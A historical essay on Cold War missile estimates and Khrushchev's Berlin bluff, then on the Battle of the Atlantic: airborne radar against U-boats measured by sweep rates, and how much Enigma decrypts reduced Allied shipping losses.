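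The correction took another year. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the Americans and British, reported that the missile gap was a hoax, but his word alone did not convince the analysts. That summer, they used better satellite photographs to identify two missile complexes under construction and to establish that many suspected sites were not missile sites. In September the estimate of the Soviet force fell to between 10 and 25 launchers. Even then, the Americans had good coverage of only a little more than half of the areas most likely to contain missile sites, and the Air Force dissented, insisting that the Soviets had about 50 launchers.

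The real gap favoured the United States by 1961 and probably as early as 1959, according to Bird and Bird.

### Khrushchev and Berlin

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, tried to use the R-7 for political advantage before any of the missiles were in service. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". The first R-7 assembled entirely at the production factory flew 12 days later. CIA analysts nevertheless accepted the claim as fact in a paper that June.

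Khrushchev mainly wanted a settlement in Germany. In November 1958 he gave the Western powers six months to agree to leave Berlin. If they didn't, he would sign a separate peace treaty with East Germany and let it control their access to the city. The NATO countries held together, and he let the deadline pass without acting. In June 1961 he gave Kennedy a new six-month deadline.

The bluff should have worked best that summer. The June estimate credited the Soviets with 50 to 100 launchers. Weapons and Warfare describes how American officials realised only gradually how far ahead the United States was. Kennedy still refused to give up West Berlin. In August East Germany began building the Berlin Wall, which stopped its citizens from leaving but left Western troops in place. On 17 October Khrushchev withdrew the deadline.

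Four days later Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defense secretary, said publicly that even after a surprise attack the United States could hit back at least as hard as the Soviets could strike first. The speech came too late to explain why Khrushchev gave way, but it made the bluff useless from then on.

Khrushchev did have the missiles to carry out his threats against Western Europe. According to the September estimate, the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within range of NATO countries. These missiles may have made some European governments more cautious, but they did not get Khrushchev what he wanted in Berlin either.

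### The American reaction

Sputnik alarmed the American public because a rocket that could launch a heavy satellite could presumably also carry a bomb to an American city. In 1958 Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which provided about a billion dollars over four years for student loans, fellowships and the teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages. The United States also founded NASA, the civilian space agency, and a new agency for advanced military research. According to Bird and Bird, the government started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once.

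Two of these programmes produced much better weapons than the R-7. Submarines fired Polaris from under water, where an enemy could hardly find them, and the first went on patrol with it in November 1960. Minuteman was kept in an underground concrete silo. Both burned solid fuel, which stays in the missile for years, so a crew could launch a Minuteman within about a minute. The first Minuteman went on alert in October 1962. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minutemen and 41 missile submarines.

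Atlas had been a top priority since 1955 and the Navy began work on Polaris in 1956, both before Sputnik. President Eisenhower thought much of the alarm excessive and resisted some of the demands for more spending. Kennedy asked Congress for extra defence money three times in 1961, and the Berlin crisis gave him another reason to spend. The build-up continued after the missile gap had disappeared. By then it had contracts, factories and supporters in Congress. The United States would have built a missile force anyway, but the Soviet lead probably made it larger and brought it forward by some years.

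### Cuba

One argument is that the early lead left the Soviet Union worse off. It frightened the United States into a build-up that the Soviets could not match for years, and Khrushchev then tried to make up the difference by putting missiles in Cuba.

The numbers make this plausible. In mid-1962 the Soviet Union had 38 ICBM launchers, while the United States had well over a hundred ICBMs and several Polaris submarines. The Soviets also had many shorter-range missiles, which could reach the United States from Cuba. They planned to install 40 launchers there, which would have roughly doubled the number of land-based missiles they could fire at American targets. During the crisis, a crew at Plesetsk put an R-7 on its pad with a nuclear warhead, the only time the missile was readied for use as a weapon.

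The shock of Sputnik also contributed to NATO's decision in December 1957 to accept American medium-range missiles in Europe. Some of them went to Turkey, which bordered the Soviet Union. Khrushchev resented the missiles there, and Kennedy secretly promised to remove them as part of the settlement of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962.

Khrushchev had other motives, though. The United States had backed an invasion of Cuba in 1961, and he wanted to protect the new communist government there from another. Even without Sputnik, the missile balance would have been against him in 1962, because the United States was already developing Atlas and Polaris. The early lead was probably one cause of the crisis, but the crisis might have happened without it.

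Khrushchev's boasts did at least some of the damage by encouraging the Americans to arm against a large missile force that did not exist, during the years when the real one was weakest. The Soviet Union could hardly have kept a satellite secret, but Khrushchev did not have to claim that it was mass-producing a missile he had decided not to mass-produce.

### Prestige and a start in space

The R-7 was of lasting value to the Soviet Union as a space rocket. Its size made it clumsy as a weapon but excellent for spaceflight. Versions of it launched the first animal into orbit in 1957, the first probe to hit the Moon in 1959 and the first person in space, Yuri Gagarin, in 1961. For several years many people abroad considered the Soviet Union, which had been in ruins in 1945, the leading country in science.

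The Soviet lead in prestige lasted longer than the lead in missiles, but it also provoked an American response. The month after Gagarin's flight, Kennedy proposed sending Americans to the Moon, and in 1969 they landed there, using a rocket that von Braun's team had designed. Sputnik had also flown over other countries without their permission, which made it awkward for the Soviet Union to object when American spy satellites did the same.

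The ability to reach space has outlasted both the prestige and the Soviet Union. Rockets descended from the R-7 still carry Russian crews into orbit. On 4 December 2024 the thousandth rocket of the family took off from Plesetsk, which the Soviets had built as a base for attacking the United States. Only three of the thousand were ballistic missiles, according to RussianSpaceWeb.

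## Airborne radar against U-boats: measured from wartime records

Both sides kept unusually good records of the Allied air campaign against German submarines. Allied airmen logged their flying hours and submarine sightings, and the German command logged where its boats were. *U-Boats in the Bay of Biscay* (McCue, 1990) uses these records to measure the effect of each new device, which nobody can do for the Me 262 or the V-2.

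In the Battle of the Atlantic, German submarines (U-boats) tried to sink the ships that supplied Britain. Many ships sailed in convoys protected by warships, and the U-boats attacked the convoys in groups called wolfpacks, which Admiral Karl Dönitz directed by radio from shore. The fleet grew from 49 boats in May 1940 to 420 in May 1943, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *50 years ago u boat peril overcome*. In March 1943 U-boats sank about 510,000 tons of Atlantic shipping, seven times as much as in March 1940. The campaign collapsed in May 1943. The Royal Navy (2021) counts 34 U-boats lost in the Atlantic that month, after which Dönitz ordered his boats to leave the ocean temporarily. They later returned but never again endangered Britain's supplies.

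### Metox and the cavity magnetron

A U-boat ran on batteries under water and had to surface to recharge them. Most boats sailed from occupied France across the Bay of Biscay, where British aircraft patrolled an area too wide to cross without surfacing. Crews learned to surface only at night. In June 1942 the British began night patrols with a radar that used waves about 1.5 metres long, and with a searchlight for the last mile, where the radar lost its target.

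Germany had a countermeasure within about three months. Metox, an existing French receiver adapted for U-boats, picked up the radar's signal and gave the crew time to dive. A warning receiver can usually detect a radar from farther away than the radar can detect the boat. The signal reaching the boat weakens with the square of the distance, but the echo also has to travel back, so it weakens with the fourth power. McCue puts the practical range of Metox at about 15 miles and that of the radar at five.

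The next British radar used ten-centimetre waves, which the cavity magnetron made practical. Bauer (2004), in *Naxos, the History of a German Mobile Radar Direction Finder 1943-1945*, credits the first powerful one to Boot and Randall in England in 1940. Earlier magnetrons had been too weak and unstable for such a radar. In the device, a magnet makes electrons circle past a ring of hollows in a metal block. The hollows resonate, like a bottle when someone blows across its neck, and their size sets the wavelength.

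Metox could not detect the new radar because the receiver covered only a limited range of wavelengths, and the radar's waves were about 15 times too short. Patrol aircraft began to carry the radar over the Bay in February 1943, and all the units due to receive it had it by April.

### The crash near Rotterdam

The Royal Air Force also wanted the magnetron for its bombers, in a radar called H2S that showed the ground below. Some people in Britain argued unsuccessfully that anti-submarine patrols should have it first, because they thought the patrols were more important than bombing Germany and less likely to give the secret away.

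On 3 February 1943 a Stirling bomber carrying H2S radar crashed near Rotterdam. (McCue dates the discovery to March, but Bauer's date fits the German minutes better.) Germany had closed its own centimetre-wave laboratories the previous November, under an order from Hitler to drop projects that would not reach the front within six months. On 15 January the air ministry had declared the closure irrevocable. It reversed its position because of the wreck, and a working group with full powers first met on 22 February, 19 days after the crash.

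Bauer (2009) follows the group's minutes in *The German Wartime Struggle to catch up with Allied Power Magnetron Technology*. The group decided to copy the British set because that was faster than designing a new one, and by late June a copy was flying on trials. The group also ordered a warning receiver called Naxos, which had a rotating aerial connected directly to a crystal detector, without tuning, so it could respond to a wide band of wavelengths. But workers were building the first Naxos receivers by hand, at three or four a day, and good crystals were scarce. In May the navy had five working receivers.

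The first naval version of Naxos was too insensitive to detect the patrol aircraft's radar, so the Germans wrongly concluded that no such radar was in use and looked for other explanations. They suspected that the British were detecting the boats' heat, and British intelligence planted false evidence to encourage this suspicion. They also found that Metox emitted radio waves. A British prisoner told them that aircraft homed in on these from enormous distances, and in early August Dönitz ordered every boat to stop using Metox. The naval command recognised the real threat only in September. An improved Naxos came into use in October but was only marginally effective, and U-boats did not have a really good receiver until April 1944.

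The minutes suggest that two American wartime analysts, Philip Morse and George Kimball, oversimplified when they suspected a "criminal lack of liaison" between the German air and naval staffs. Besides its Naxos sets, the navy was due to receive one of the six copied radars in the summer, so some of its officers must have known that British bombers carried ten-centimetre radar. They seem to have missed that patrol aircraft carried it too, but they knew that something had changed. In early June a captain on Dönitz's staff wrote in a German newspaper that the Allies had a new long-range "submarine finder", according to the Grey River Argus' *Sinking of U-Boats* (1943).

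### The losses of spring and summer 1943

Germany suffered its worst U-boat losses in the eight months between the crash and the first useful Naxos radar detector. Aircraft sank 44 U-boats in the Bay of Biscay between January 1942 and January 1944, 32 of them from April to September 1943. *F.d.U./B.d.U.'S War Log*, the German command's log on U-boat Archive, records 19 boats lost in all theatres in February 1943, out of a fleet of about 420. In May, Germany lost almost twice as many in the Atlantic alone.

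The new radar was only part of the reason for this. Bay patrols sank only seven boats in May, one of them Italian, so most of the 34 were lost elsewhere, many in battles with convoy escorts.

Several things also changed in the Bay at once. In April Dönitz told his crews to cross on the surface by day and fight off aircraft with their guns, so airmen could find many U-boats by eye. Attacks were also becoming deadlier, as aircrews set their depth charges to explode nearer the surface and spaced them better. In March, 42 sightings led to one sinking, and in July, 81 led to 13. Sinkings are therefore a poor measure of the radar's effect, and McCue mainly used sightings.

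### The operational sweep rate

The number of sightings is not enough by itself, because it also rises when more aircraft fly or more U-boats cross. Wartime analysts corrected for both with a measure called the operational sweep rate:

*sweep rate = sightings ÷ (U-boats per square mile × flying hours)*

Suppose ten U-boats are spread over 100,000 square miles of sea, or one for every 10,000 square miles. If aircraft fly 1,000 hours and make ten sightings, they have found as many boats as a perfect searcher would find in 100,000 square miles, so their sweep rate is 100 square miles an hour.

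The searchable part of the Bay covered 130,000 square miles. McCue took sightings and flying hours from Allied records. He took the number of U-boats present from Dönitz's war diary, which was more reliable than the Allied estimates made at the time. The sweep rates below are calculated from his figures, without seasonal adjustment.

| Month | Sightings | Flying hours | Average U-boats in the Bay | Sweep rate (square miles an hour) | U-boats sunk |
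|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1942 | 26 | 2,600 | 5.2 | 249 | 0 |
| September 1942 | 39 | 4,100 | 5.8 | 213 | 1 |
| December 1942 | 14 | 3,400 | 9.1 | 59 | 0 |
| March 1943 | 42 | 4,600 | 11.5 | 104 | 1 |
| May 1943 | 98 | 5,350 | 11.4 | 210 | 7 |
| July 1943 | 81 | 8,700 | 10.3 | 118 | 13 |
| August 1943 | 7 | 7,000 | 5.5 | 24 | 5 |
| October 1943 | 12 | 6,000 | 10.3 | 25 | 0 |
| January 1944 | 22 | 5,000 | 11.3 | 51 | 3 |

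By December 1942, when most boats had Metox, the sweep rate had fallen by about three quarters. By May 1943, the ten-centimetre radar had restored it to roughly its level of the previous summer, but no higher.

The sweep rate collapsed in August, two months before the improved Naxos arrived. In July Dönitz had ordered his boats to stay submerged for as much of the crossing as possible, and in August he cut back operations and sent the remaining traffic along the Spanish coast. A change of tactics therefore did more than the new receiver to end the radar's success in the Bay. The radar's usable period was about six months from April if Naxos counts as the countermeasure, or three to four months if the order to stay submerged does.

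### Season, backlash and the five-month limit

The British introduced their radars in spring and the Germans usually answered in autumn, so longer summer days could also explain why the airmen saw more in those months. McCue tested this in two ways. He first used Fourier analysis, which breaks a series of numbers into regular waves, to remove the wave that repeated every 12 months. He then compared the sweep rate with hours of daylight, which explained only 14 per cent of its variation. With either correction, searching still generally improved after British innovations and got worse after German ones. The first method probably understates these effects, because it also removes any effect of the innovations that happened to follow a yearly cycle.

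McCue next estimated the average effect of a single innovation. He gave each one the same weight, whether it was a radar, a receiver or an order to stay submerged, and calculated how the adjusted sweep rate changed over the following months. New devices and tactics worked immediately, but after six to eight weeks the sweep rate swung past its old level, to the disadvantage of the side that had innovated. It then kept swinging back and forth, by less each time.

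The enemy's response, overconfidence, or crews losing interest in a new method could each explain the backlash. Dönitz ordered maximum submergence in 1942 and never withdrew the order, but his captains gradually stopped obeying it, so he had to issue it again in 1943.

McCue also tested how well one month's performance predicted performance in later months. The adjusted sweep rates were loosely correlated within five-month blocks but not over longer periods. He took this to mean that some innovation upset the contest about every five months. However, the correlations within the blocks narrowly failed the usual test of statistical significance.

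These estimates are fragile. The British curve is based on two radars and 24 monthly readings, and it has about as many points as readings, so a few odd months could have changed its shape. The immediate effect is fairly believable because it also appears in the raw figures, but the timing of the backlash is much less certain.

### An earlier Naxos

To work out what this meant for Allied shipping, McCue built a model that tracks U-boat movements month by month. New boats from Germany join those already in the Atlantic. Some boats refuel at sea from tanker submarines and stay another month. The rest return through the Bay to the French ports, which can repair at most 40 boats a month, and then cross the Bay again to the Atlantic. Boats risk being sunk on every crossing and in every convoy battle. In one of McCue's illustrations, a boat has a 10 per cent chance of being sighted on each crossing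 and a 33 per cent chance of being sunk if sighted, so it is sunk on about 3 per cent of crossings.

The model gives 1,707 merchant ships sunk between January 1942 and January 1944, compared with an actual total of 1,650. This match is weaker evidence for the model than it looks, because about four fifths of the modelled sinkings are ships sailing alone, for which McCue fitted a curve to the actual losses.

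He then changed one thing at a time:

| Change to history | Effect on merchant ships sunk |
|---|---|
| Naxos in use from April 1943 | 7 more |
| No convoy escorts | 80 more |
| No Bay patrols, so U-boats cross on the surface | 145 more |
| Twice the repair capacity in France | 156 more |
| Maximum submergence throughout | 139 fewer |
| No tanker submarines | 484 fewer |

(For maximum submergence, McCue's text gives a difference of about 40, but his totals imply 139.)

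If Naxos had been working six months sooner, the Allies would have lost only seven more ships. It would have saved many U-boats, since airmen made only 46 sightings when it did come into use, compared with the 149 expected from earlier experience. But by mid-1943 few merchant ships still sailed alone, and the repair yards in France had such a long backlog that many of the boats Naxos saved would have waited months for repairs. The Allies were also sinking U-boat tankers with the help of decrypted German messages, so the boats that did get out had less time to hunt.

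Seven is probably too low. The small effect of removing the escorts suggests the model counts the U-boats they sank but not the attacks they prevented, and it may miss similar effects elsewhere. The model also assumes that the Allies would not have responded to an earlier Naxos. Still, the true number would have to be many times larger to rival the effect of the tankers or the repair yards.

### The career of a device that can be defeated

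McCue concludes that a device can be useful even if the enemy is certain to defeat it eventually, because the enemy first has to notice the device, agree on what it is, and then build and distribute a countermeasure. The physicist Herbert York had warned against "the fallacy of the last move", the belief that an innovation will give a permanent advantage. McCue warns against the opposite mistake, thinking that nothing is worth building because someone will eventually counter it. In his view, a series of temporary advantages can be worth as much as a permanent one.

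The ten-centimetre radar supports this quite well, since the Germans had an example for seven months before they understood what it was doing to their submarines. But this was one campaign against one opponent, whose industry was badly overstretched. The same opponent countered the earlier radar in about three months, because a suitable receiver already existed, and recovered from chaff within weeks. A state that expects its enemy to take eight months may have less time than that.

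The patrols also took less labor than building the U-boats they sank. McCue estimates that the Allies spent about 78,000 hours of work, including maintenance, for each U-boat they sank in the Bay, while Germany needed at least 250,000 hours to build one.

Airborne radar remained useful after the Germans introduced the Naxos warning receiver, because a U-boat that dived at every warning crossed the Bay of Biscay more slowly and had less time left to look for convoys. By McCue's estimate, a boat could expect about three false alarms on each crossing and needed half an hour on the surface to recharge its batteries after every dive.

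## Codebreaking: estimated from decrypts and sinkings

A decrypted message could place a U-boat inside a square 11 kilometres wide in the middle of the Atlantic, while airborne radar could find one only when an aircraft was already fairly close. Decrypts sometimes also gave the U-boat's next orders. The Allies read German naval messages for most of the last four years of the war, and enough of those messages survive for researchers to estimate how many ships the decrypts saved.

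### Enigma, cribs and the bombe

The German armed forces enciphered much of their radio traffic on Enigma, a portable machine with a keyboard and a lamp for each letter. Pressing a key sent a current through a plugboard and a row of wired wheels, called rotors, and lit the lamp for a different letter. The rotors then moved, so the same key usually lit a different lamp the next time. The receiver set an identical machine to the same starting position, typed the enciphered text and read the original from the lamps. The Germans changed the settings daily, and there were too many possible settings to try one by one.

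The codebreakers therefore started from a crib, a piece of text that they expected to find somewhere in a message. Oehlen (2025), in *Enigma*, gives the example of weather messages that consistently began VONVONWEWABOULOGNE, "from weather station Boulogne". Enigma never enciphered a letter as itself, so the codebreakers could rule out any position where a letter of the crib matched the corresponding letter of the enciphered text. A machine called the bombe then ran through the rotor settings and rejected those that could not have produced the enciphered text from the crib. Alan Turing and Gordon Welchman designed it for Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, building on earlier Polish work. The air force sometimes laid mines in a chosen area just to make the Germans report them in predictable words.

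Like any lead based on secret intelligence, this one could last only while the enemy did not know about it, and even a routine cipher change could end it by accident.

### The lead won, lost and regained

Bletchley Park was regularly reading German air force messages by the spring of 1940, but British commanders could do little with them. Harry Hinsley, a Bletchley veteran who became the official historian of British intelligence, blamed a lack of secure communications and of expertise. According to Hinsley's *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (1992), the defenders of Crete had the full German plan of attack in May 1941 and still lost the island, though they inflicted heavy losses on the Germans.

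The navy's Enigma was harder to break. In May 1941 a British boarding party took a machine and its papers from a damaged submarine, U-110. The British had already put the German crew below deck, and the boat sank under tow, so the Germans never learned of the capture. According to *Ultra and the Campaign Against the U-Boats in World War II* (Russell, 1980), Bletchley Park read naval messages within about 48 hours for the rest of the year. The Admiralty used them to steer convoys around the U-boats.

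U-boats sank an average of 282,000 tons of shipping a month in the four months to June 1941, and 120,000 a month for the rest of the year. Hinsley cites a calculation that Ultra saved about 350 ships in those later months, allowing for the growing number of U-boats at sea. The estimate seems to assume that more boats would otherwise have sunk proportionately more ships. A third of the operational fleet also left the Atlantic for the Mediterranean. Hinsley credits Ultra with that too, because decrypts had helped the British sink so many Italian supply ships that Germany sent U-boats to help. Oehlen sees no dramatic fall in monthly losses when the British first broke the code, and suggests that they were still learning to use it.

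In February 1942 the Atlantic U-boats switched to a new version of Enigma with a fourth rotor, and the Allies could not read their messages for ten months. Monthly sinkings doubled or tripled during the blackout, but the new machine does not explain all of the increase. The United States had just entered the war, and from January U-boats were attacking unescorted ships along its coast, where there were no convoys to route around them. The German navy saw no immediate change in its results after the upgrade and took this as a sign that the old version had been safe.

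In October 1942 two British sailors died while recovering Enigma papers from the sinking U-559, as Heroes of Our Time's *peril on the sea the value of intelligence* recounts. Bletchley Park broke the four-rotor key in mid-December. At first the decrypts mostly came too late to use, but by February 1943 the average delay was little more than a day.

### Germany was reading Allied messages too

For much of this time the German navy's codebreakers were reading the Allied convoy cipher. From January to May 1943 they had useful information on almost three quarters of the North Atlantic convoys. The Operations Evaluation Group's *Evaluation of the Role of Decryption Intelligence in the Operational Phase*, a top-secret American report of 1953, measured the value of this intelligence by comparing the convoys whose messages Germany had read within a week with the other convoys. The figures cover July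 1942 to March 1944, except for the summer of 1943, when U-boats did not attack these convoys.

| | Germany had useful decrypts | Germany did not |
|---|---|---|
| Convoys | 98 | 168 |
| Found by U-boats | 48 (49%) | 43 (26%) |
| Lost at least one ship | 36 (37%) | 29 (17%) |
| Ships sunk | 162 | 101 |

The convoys in the right-hand column lost an average of 0.6 ships each. At that rate the other 98 would have lost about 59 ships instead of 162, so the Allies lost about 100 ships because of German codebreaking, as the report also estimates. This is probably too high. While Dönitz's boats were chasing a convoy he had read about, they could not look for others, so the convoys in the right-hand column were safer than they would have been if Germany had read nothing. Behrens, who wrote the report, made a lower estimate of just over 60 ships a year later in *Effects on U-Boat Performance of Intelligence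 from Decryption of Allied Communication* (1954), counting only the convoys for which Dönitz's war diary mentions decrypts.

In March 1943 Dönitz learned from a decrypt that the convoy HX 229 had changed course, so he cancelled an order he had given only a few hours earlier and sent his U-boats after it. They sank 22 ships from HX 229 and a nearby convoy. But the Allies had a codebreaking lead of their own. American codebreakers read the new order promptly and concluded from its timing that Germany was reading the Allied cipher. The Allies changed the cipher in June, which ended Germany's lead, and Germany got almost nothing useful from convoy messages after that.

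Because the Allied messages they read gave only approximate U-boat positions, German investigators wrongly concluded that the positions came from bearings on the boats' radio signals. The Allies also took such bearings, but a fix typically covered about 10,000 square miles.

### 43,272 decrypts

Oehlen used software to extract dates, boats and positions from scans of all 43,272 U-boat messages in the British archives from December 1942 to May 1945, and matched them to the records of 676 U-boats and the ships they sank. The matched records identify, for each day, which boats had given away their positions.

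The simplest test compares odd and even dates. German operators changed Enigma's outer settings every day but the inner ones only on odd dates, so on even dates part of the key was the same as the day before. The Allies took an average of 30 hours to find a key, but they found even-day keys about eight hours sooner than odd-day ones. U-boats hit 23% fewer merchant ships on even dates, while U-boat losses showed no such pattern. The comparison isolates the effect of faster codebreaking if nothing else in the Atlantic followed a two-day cycle.

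That assumption is plausible, but the timing is puzzling. An even-day key that took about 26 hours to find was not available until the next day, so much of the benefit should have fallen on odd dates. The absolute difference in losses between odd and even days was also about as large in the months when the Allies could read nothing, although losses were then so high that the difference was only 6% of the average and not statistically significant. Oehlen presents the result as only suggestive.

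The main evidence comes from an event study that follows individual U-boats for five days before and after a decrypt revealed their position. It compares them with boats that were on patrol on the day of the decrypt and had not given away their position then or in the previous five days. An average boat sank 0.89 merchant ships per hundred days on patrol. After a decrypt revealed a boat's position, its rate fell by 0.72, about 80% of the average, for at least five days.

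This design assumes that the two groups would have gone on sinking ships at similar relative rates if the Allies had read none of the messages. Their rates moved together in the five days beforehand. The result also held when Oehlen left out messages that mentioned convoys, which boats often sent during or after an attack. Messages without a position had almost no effect, so the fall is unlikely to come simply from boats using the radio and giving the Allies a bearing.

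Some doubt remains because many position messages arranged for a boat to meet a tanker, and a boat on its way to refuel is less likely to attack ships, whether or not the Allies read its messages. The 80% is also a little high because it is measured against the average of 0.89, which already includes days when the Allies knew where a boat was. If those made up about half of all patrol days, the fall compared with an undetected boat was nearer 60%. Either would be a very large effect.

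### From one boat to 421 ships

To estimate the total, Oehlen first multiplied the effect by the number of times decrypts gave away a boat:

*ships saved by rerouting = 7,443 revelations × 6 days × 0.0072 ships a day ≈ 322*

The estimate for the other 99 ships comes from a simulation. U-boats revealed by decrypts were slightly more likely to be sunk, which prevented them from attacking later. Oehlen modelled U-boats moving between port, patrol and destruction, removed the extra risk due to decrypts and ran the model 100 times. The typical run had about six more boats on patrol each day, or 5,200 extra patrol days by the end of the war. The estimated total is 421 ships and about 6,700 lives saved. U-boats sank 601 merchant ships in the period, so on this estimate the decrypts prevented about 40% of the losses that would otherwise have occurred.

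Both parts of the estimate look somewhat high. A boat that reported its position on Monday and again on Wednesday seems to count for 12 days of protection, although the two periods overlap and cover only eight days. If boats had revealed themselves at random on a tenth of their patrol days, correcting for such overlaps would reduce the 322 ships to about 255. Repeated reports may also have made the measured effect per day too small, which would lower the estimate. The simulation counts 0.019 ships sunk for each extra patrol day, about twice the average boat's rate. At the average rate, the total would be roughly 300 ships, or a third of potential losses.

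Oehlen got a similar figure with a different method, comparing German submarines with Italian and Japanese ones in the four months before and after December 1942. Sinkings by German submarines fell by about 32% relative to the others. The comparison is rough because Japanese submarines were fighting a different war in another ocean, but it makes a true figure between 30 and 40% more plausible.

Bletchley Park cost Britain at least $50 million during the war. A standard cargo ship cost $1.8 million, so even 300 of them were worth more than ten times as much, not counting crews and cargoes. The comparison excludes American spending on codebreaking.

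The Operations Evaluation Group had tried to measure the same benefit in 1953 and given up. It checked whether groups of U-boats found fewer convoys when the Allies had read their orders in time. The U-boats found convoys in 16 of 20 such cases, and in 15 of 17 when the decrypts were late or missing. So small a difference fits poorly with Oehlen's explanation that the Allies saved ships by rerouting them. But there were few cases, and by the spring of 1943 the patrol lines were so long that a convoy often had no way around. A convoy that met only the end of a line could still escape most of the boats in it.

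### Using a secret and keeping it

The decrypts did much less harm to the U-boats themselves. Five days after a decrypt revealed a boat's position, that boat was 1.1 percentage points less likely to be afloat than one in the comparison group, so the Allies sank about one extra boat for every 90 such decrypts. The effect was small because the ocean is large and many decrypts came too late. Oehlen argues that the Allies also held back on purpose.

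The argument depends on what the Germans could observe. Dönitz knew exactly how many boats he had lost and roughly where, but when a patrol line missed a convoy, he could attribute it to fog, a storm or bad luck. The Allies could therefore use decrypts freely to route convoys away from submarines, but had to be careful about using them to sink submarines.

Oehlen puts this into a simple model. The Allies choose how many ships to save or U-boats to sink, *s*, and their immediate benefit is

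*s − s² ÷ 2θ*

where θ is larger the better their intelligence. If there were no future to consider, the best choice would be *s* = θ. But the Germans see *s* plus or minus some luck, and if the result looks too good they buy a new cipher. The Allies therefore choose less than θ. They hold back less when luck plays a greater part in the outcome, or when little of the war is left.

The sinkings fit this fairly well. Decrypts mainly endangered the most successful captains, whose boats were 1.9 percentage points less likely to survive, and had almost no effect on the rest. The effect was also larger in 1944 and 1945 than before. Oehlen acknowledges that scarce aircraft could explain why the effect fell mainly on the most successful captains, and that better radar could explain why it was larger in the later years.

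Oehlen also finds that decrypts led to more sinkings in American waters than in British ones, and takes this as a sign that the British were more cautious. This evidence is weaker because the dividing line runs just west of Cornwall, so the "American" side includes most of the Atlantic, where British and Canadian forces sank many U-boats.

Documents from the time leave little doubt that the Allies were cautious in using decrypts. Admiralty orders forbade any operation that might arouse the enemy's suspicion. In the Mediterranean, according to a 1945 report by an officer at Bletchley Park, the Allies did not attack a supply ship unless a second source, such as a reconnaissance aircraft, had also reported it. Kenneth Knowles, who led the American U-boat tracking effort, recalled that his British counterpart wanted to protect Ultra "at all costs", while the Americans used it more aggressively.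 The British also encouraged a rumour that they had a radar able to detect U-boats at very long range, which matched the German navy's suspicions about radar.

The Allies sometimes risked revealing that they were reading German messages. In June 1941 the British used decrypts to find and destroy much of the German supply fleet, and the German navy opened an inquiry into how they had done it. Russell reports that the inquiry blamed spies and chance. In the spring of 1943 the Allies learned of several U-boat refuelling points in good time but left them alone, either to protect the source or because they had no ships to send. That summer, American carrier groups hunted U-boats at their refuelling points in mid-Atlantic. The Operations Evaluation Group calculated that a boat had a 2% chance of being sunk on each day that a recent decrypt gave away its position, and a 0.6% chance on other days.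 The threefold difference is uncertain because only five boats were sunk on days with a recent decrypt.

Oehlen's simulation suggests that the Allies would have saved about 80 more ships if they had used decrypts against U-boats as effectively from the start as they did in 1944 and 1945. That is a rough upper limit on the number of ships lost because the Allies were cautious in using decrypts. Losing access again for ten months could easily have led to greater losses.

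Some U-boat captains may have guessed that Enigma had been broken. Over their careers, the more successful captains began reporting their positions less often, on about 3% of days instead of 4%, while the others reported as often as before. Several German inquiries still concluded that Enigma was secure. Their experts knew that it could be broken in theory but thought this would take too long to be useful.

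### Escorts, aircraft and shipyards

Codebreaking does not easily explain the U-boats' defeat in May 1943, because the Allies had been reading their messages since December. Fisher argues in *Numbers are Essential* that only the number of ships and aircraft changed suddenly between the disasters of March and the victory of May. The number of escorts assigned to the main Atlantic convoys rose from about 75 to 95, six new support groups joined them, and the number of very-long-range aircraft almost doubled, from 18 to 35. Fisher estimates that the fighting strength at sea grew by 70 to 90% in a few weeks.

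Extra escorts had a disproportionate effect. The physicist Patrick Blackett, who led the Admiralty's operational research, found that a U-boat's chance of getting through depended on the number of escorts per mile of the convoy's edge. Doubling the number of merchant ships lengthens the edge by only about 40%, so 12 escorts protect 60 ships considerably better than six protect 30.

Hinsley agrees that by March the U-boat fleet was too large to avoid, and that the victory would have been impossible without the new escorts, aircraft and radar. But he thinks Ultra made the victory complete by showing the Allies where to use them. The two views are compatible, because Fisher explains why the battle turned in those particular weeks, while Oehlen's figures cover the whole period to 1945.

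Preventing a third or more of the losses is a large effect in a campaign, but whether it changes the war depends on how close the side losing ships is to collapse. For most of the period covered by Oehlen's data, the Allies were not close. Keegan (2007), in *The Battle of the Atlantic*, cites the historian Clay Blair's count that U-boats sank 272 of the 43,526 ships that sailed in transatlantic convoys, or 0.6%. American yards built 2,710 cargo ships of the Liberty type alone, and the government cancelled hundreds of shipbuilding contracts before the war ended. The yards could have replaced another 300 or 400 ships, though not the crews, and not always in time. The losses would have hurt most in early 1943, when supplies for Britain were already tight.

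### How much Ultra shortened the war

Hinsley rejected the claim that Ultra won the war. Britain survived until 1941 with little help from it, and once the Soviet Union and the United States were fighting Germany, he thought the Allies would have won without it. But he was equally sure that Ultra shortened the war.

Hinsley argued that Ultra helped stop the German general Erwin Rommel from reaching Cairo in the summer of 1942. If Egypt had fallen, the Allies would have needed at least another year to clear North Africa. Without Ultra they would also have taken longer to beat the U-boats, and so could not have invaded France in 1944. By the time they could invade, Germany would have had stronger coastal defences, better submarines and more jets. Hinsley thought it reasonable to believe that the invasion might have had to wait until 1946.

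The argument is strongest on the details he could check. Before the Normandy landings, for instance, the Allies correctly located all but two of the 58 German divisions in the west. The argument gets weaker with each further step, because the Allies would have reacted to setbacks, perhaps by moving bombers to the Atlantic earlier.

Even if the invasion had been delayed by two years, the war might not have lasted two years longer. The Soviet army might have reached Berlin without the invasion, and the atomic bomb was ready in the summer of 1945. Hinsley raised both possibilities and said nobody could know what would have happened. Ultra was probably decisive in some campaigns, including the defence of Egypt, and it probably shortened the war, but any estimate of how much is a guess.

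### Midway

The clearest case of codebreaking deciding a single battle is Midway, in the Pacific. In May 1942 American codebreakers in Hawaii, who could read parts of the main Japanese naval code, learned that Japan was about to attack a place it called AF. They suspected this was Midway, a small American island base. To check, they had the base send an uncoded radio message saying its water plant had broken down, and the Japanese soon reported that AF was short of water.

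Admiral Chester Nimitz sent all three of his available aircraft carriers to wait north-east of Midway. On 4 June their dive bombers surprised the Japanese fleet and by the end of the day had fatally damaged four carriers. The Americans lost one. Decrypts explain why the American carriers were there, but it was largely luck that the dive bombers arrived while the Japanese fighters were busy with other attackers close to the water.

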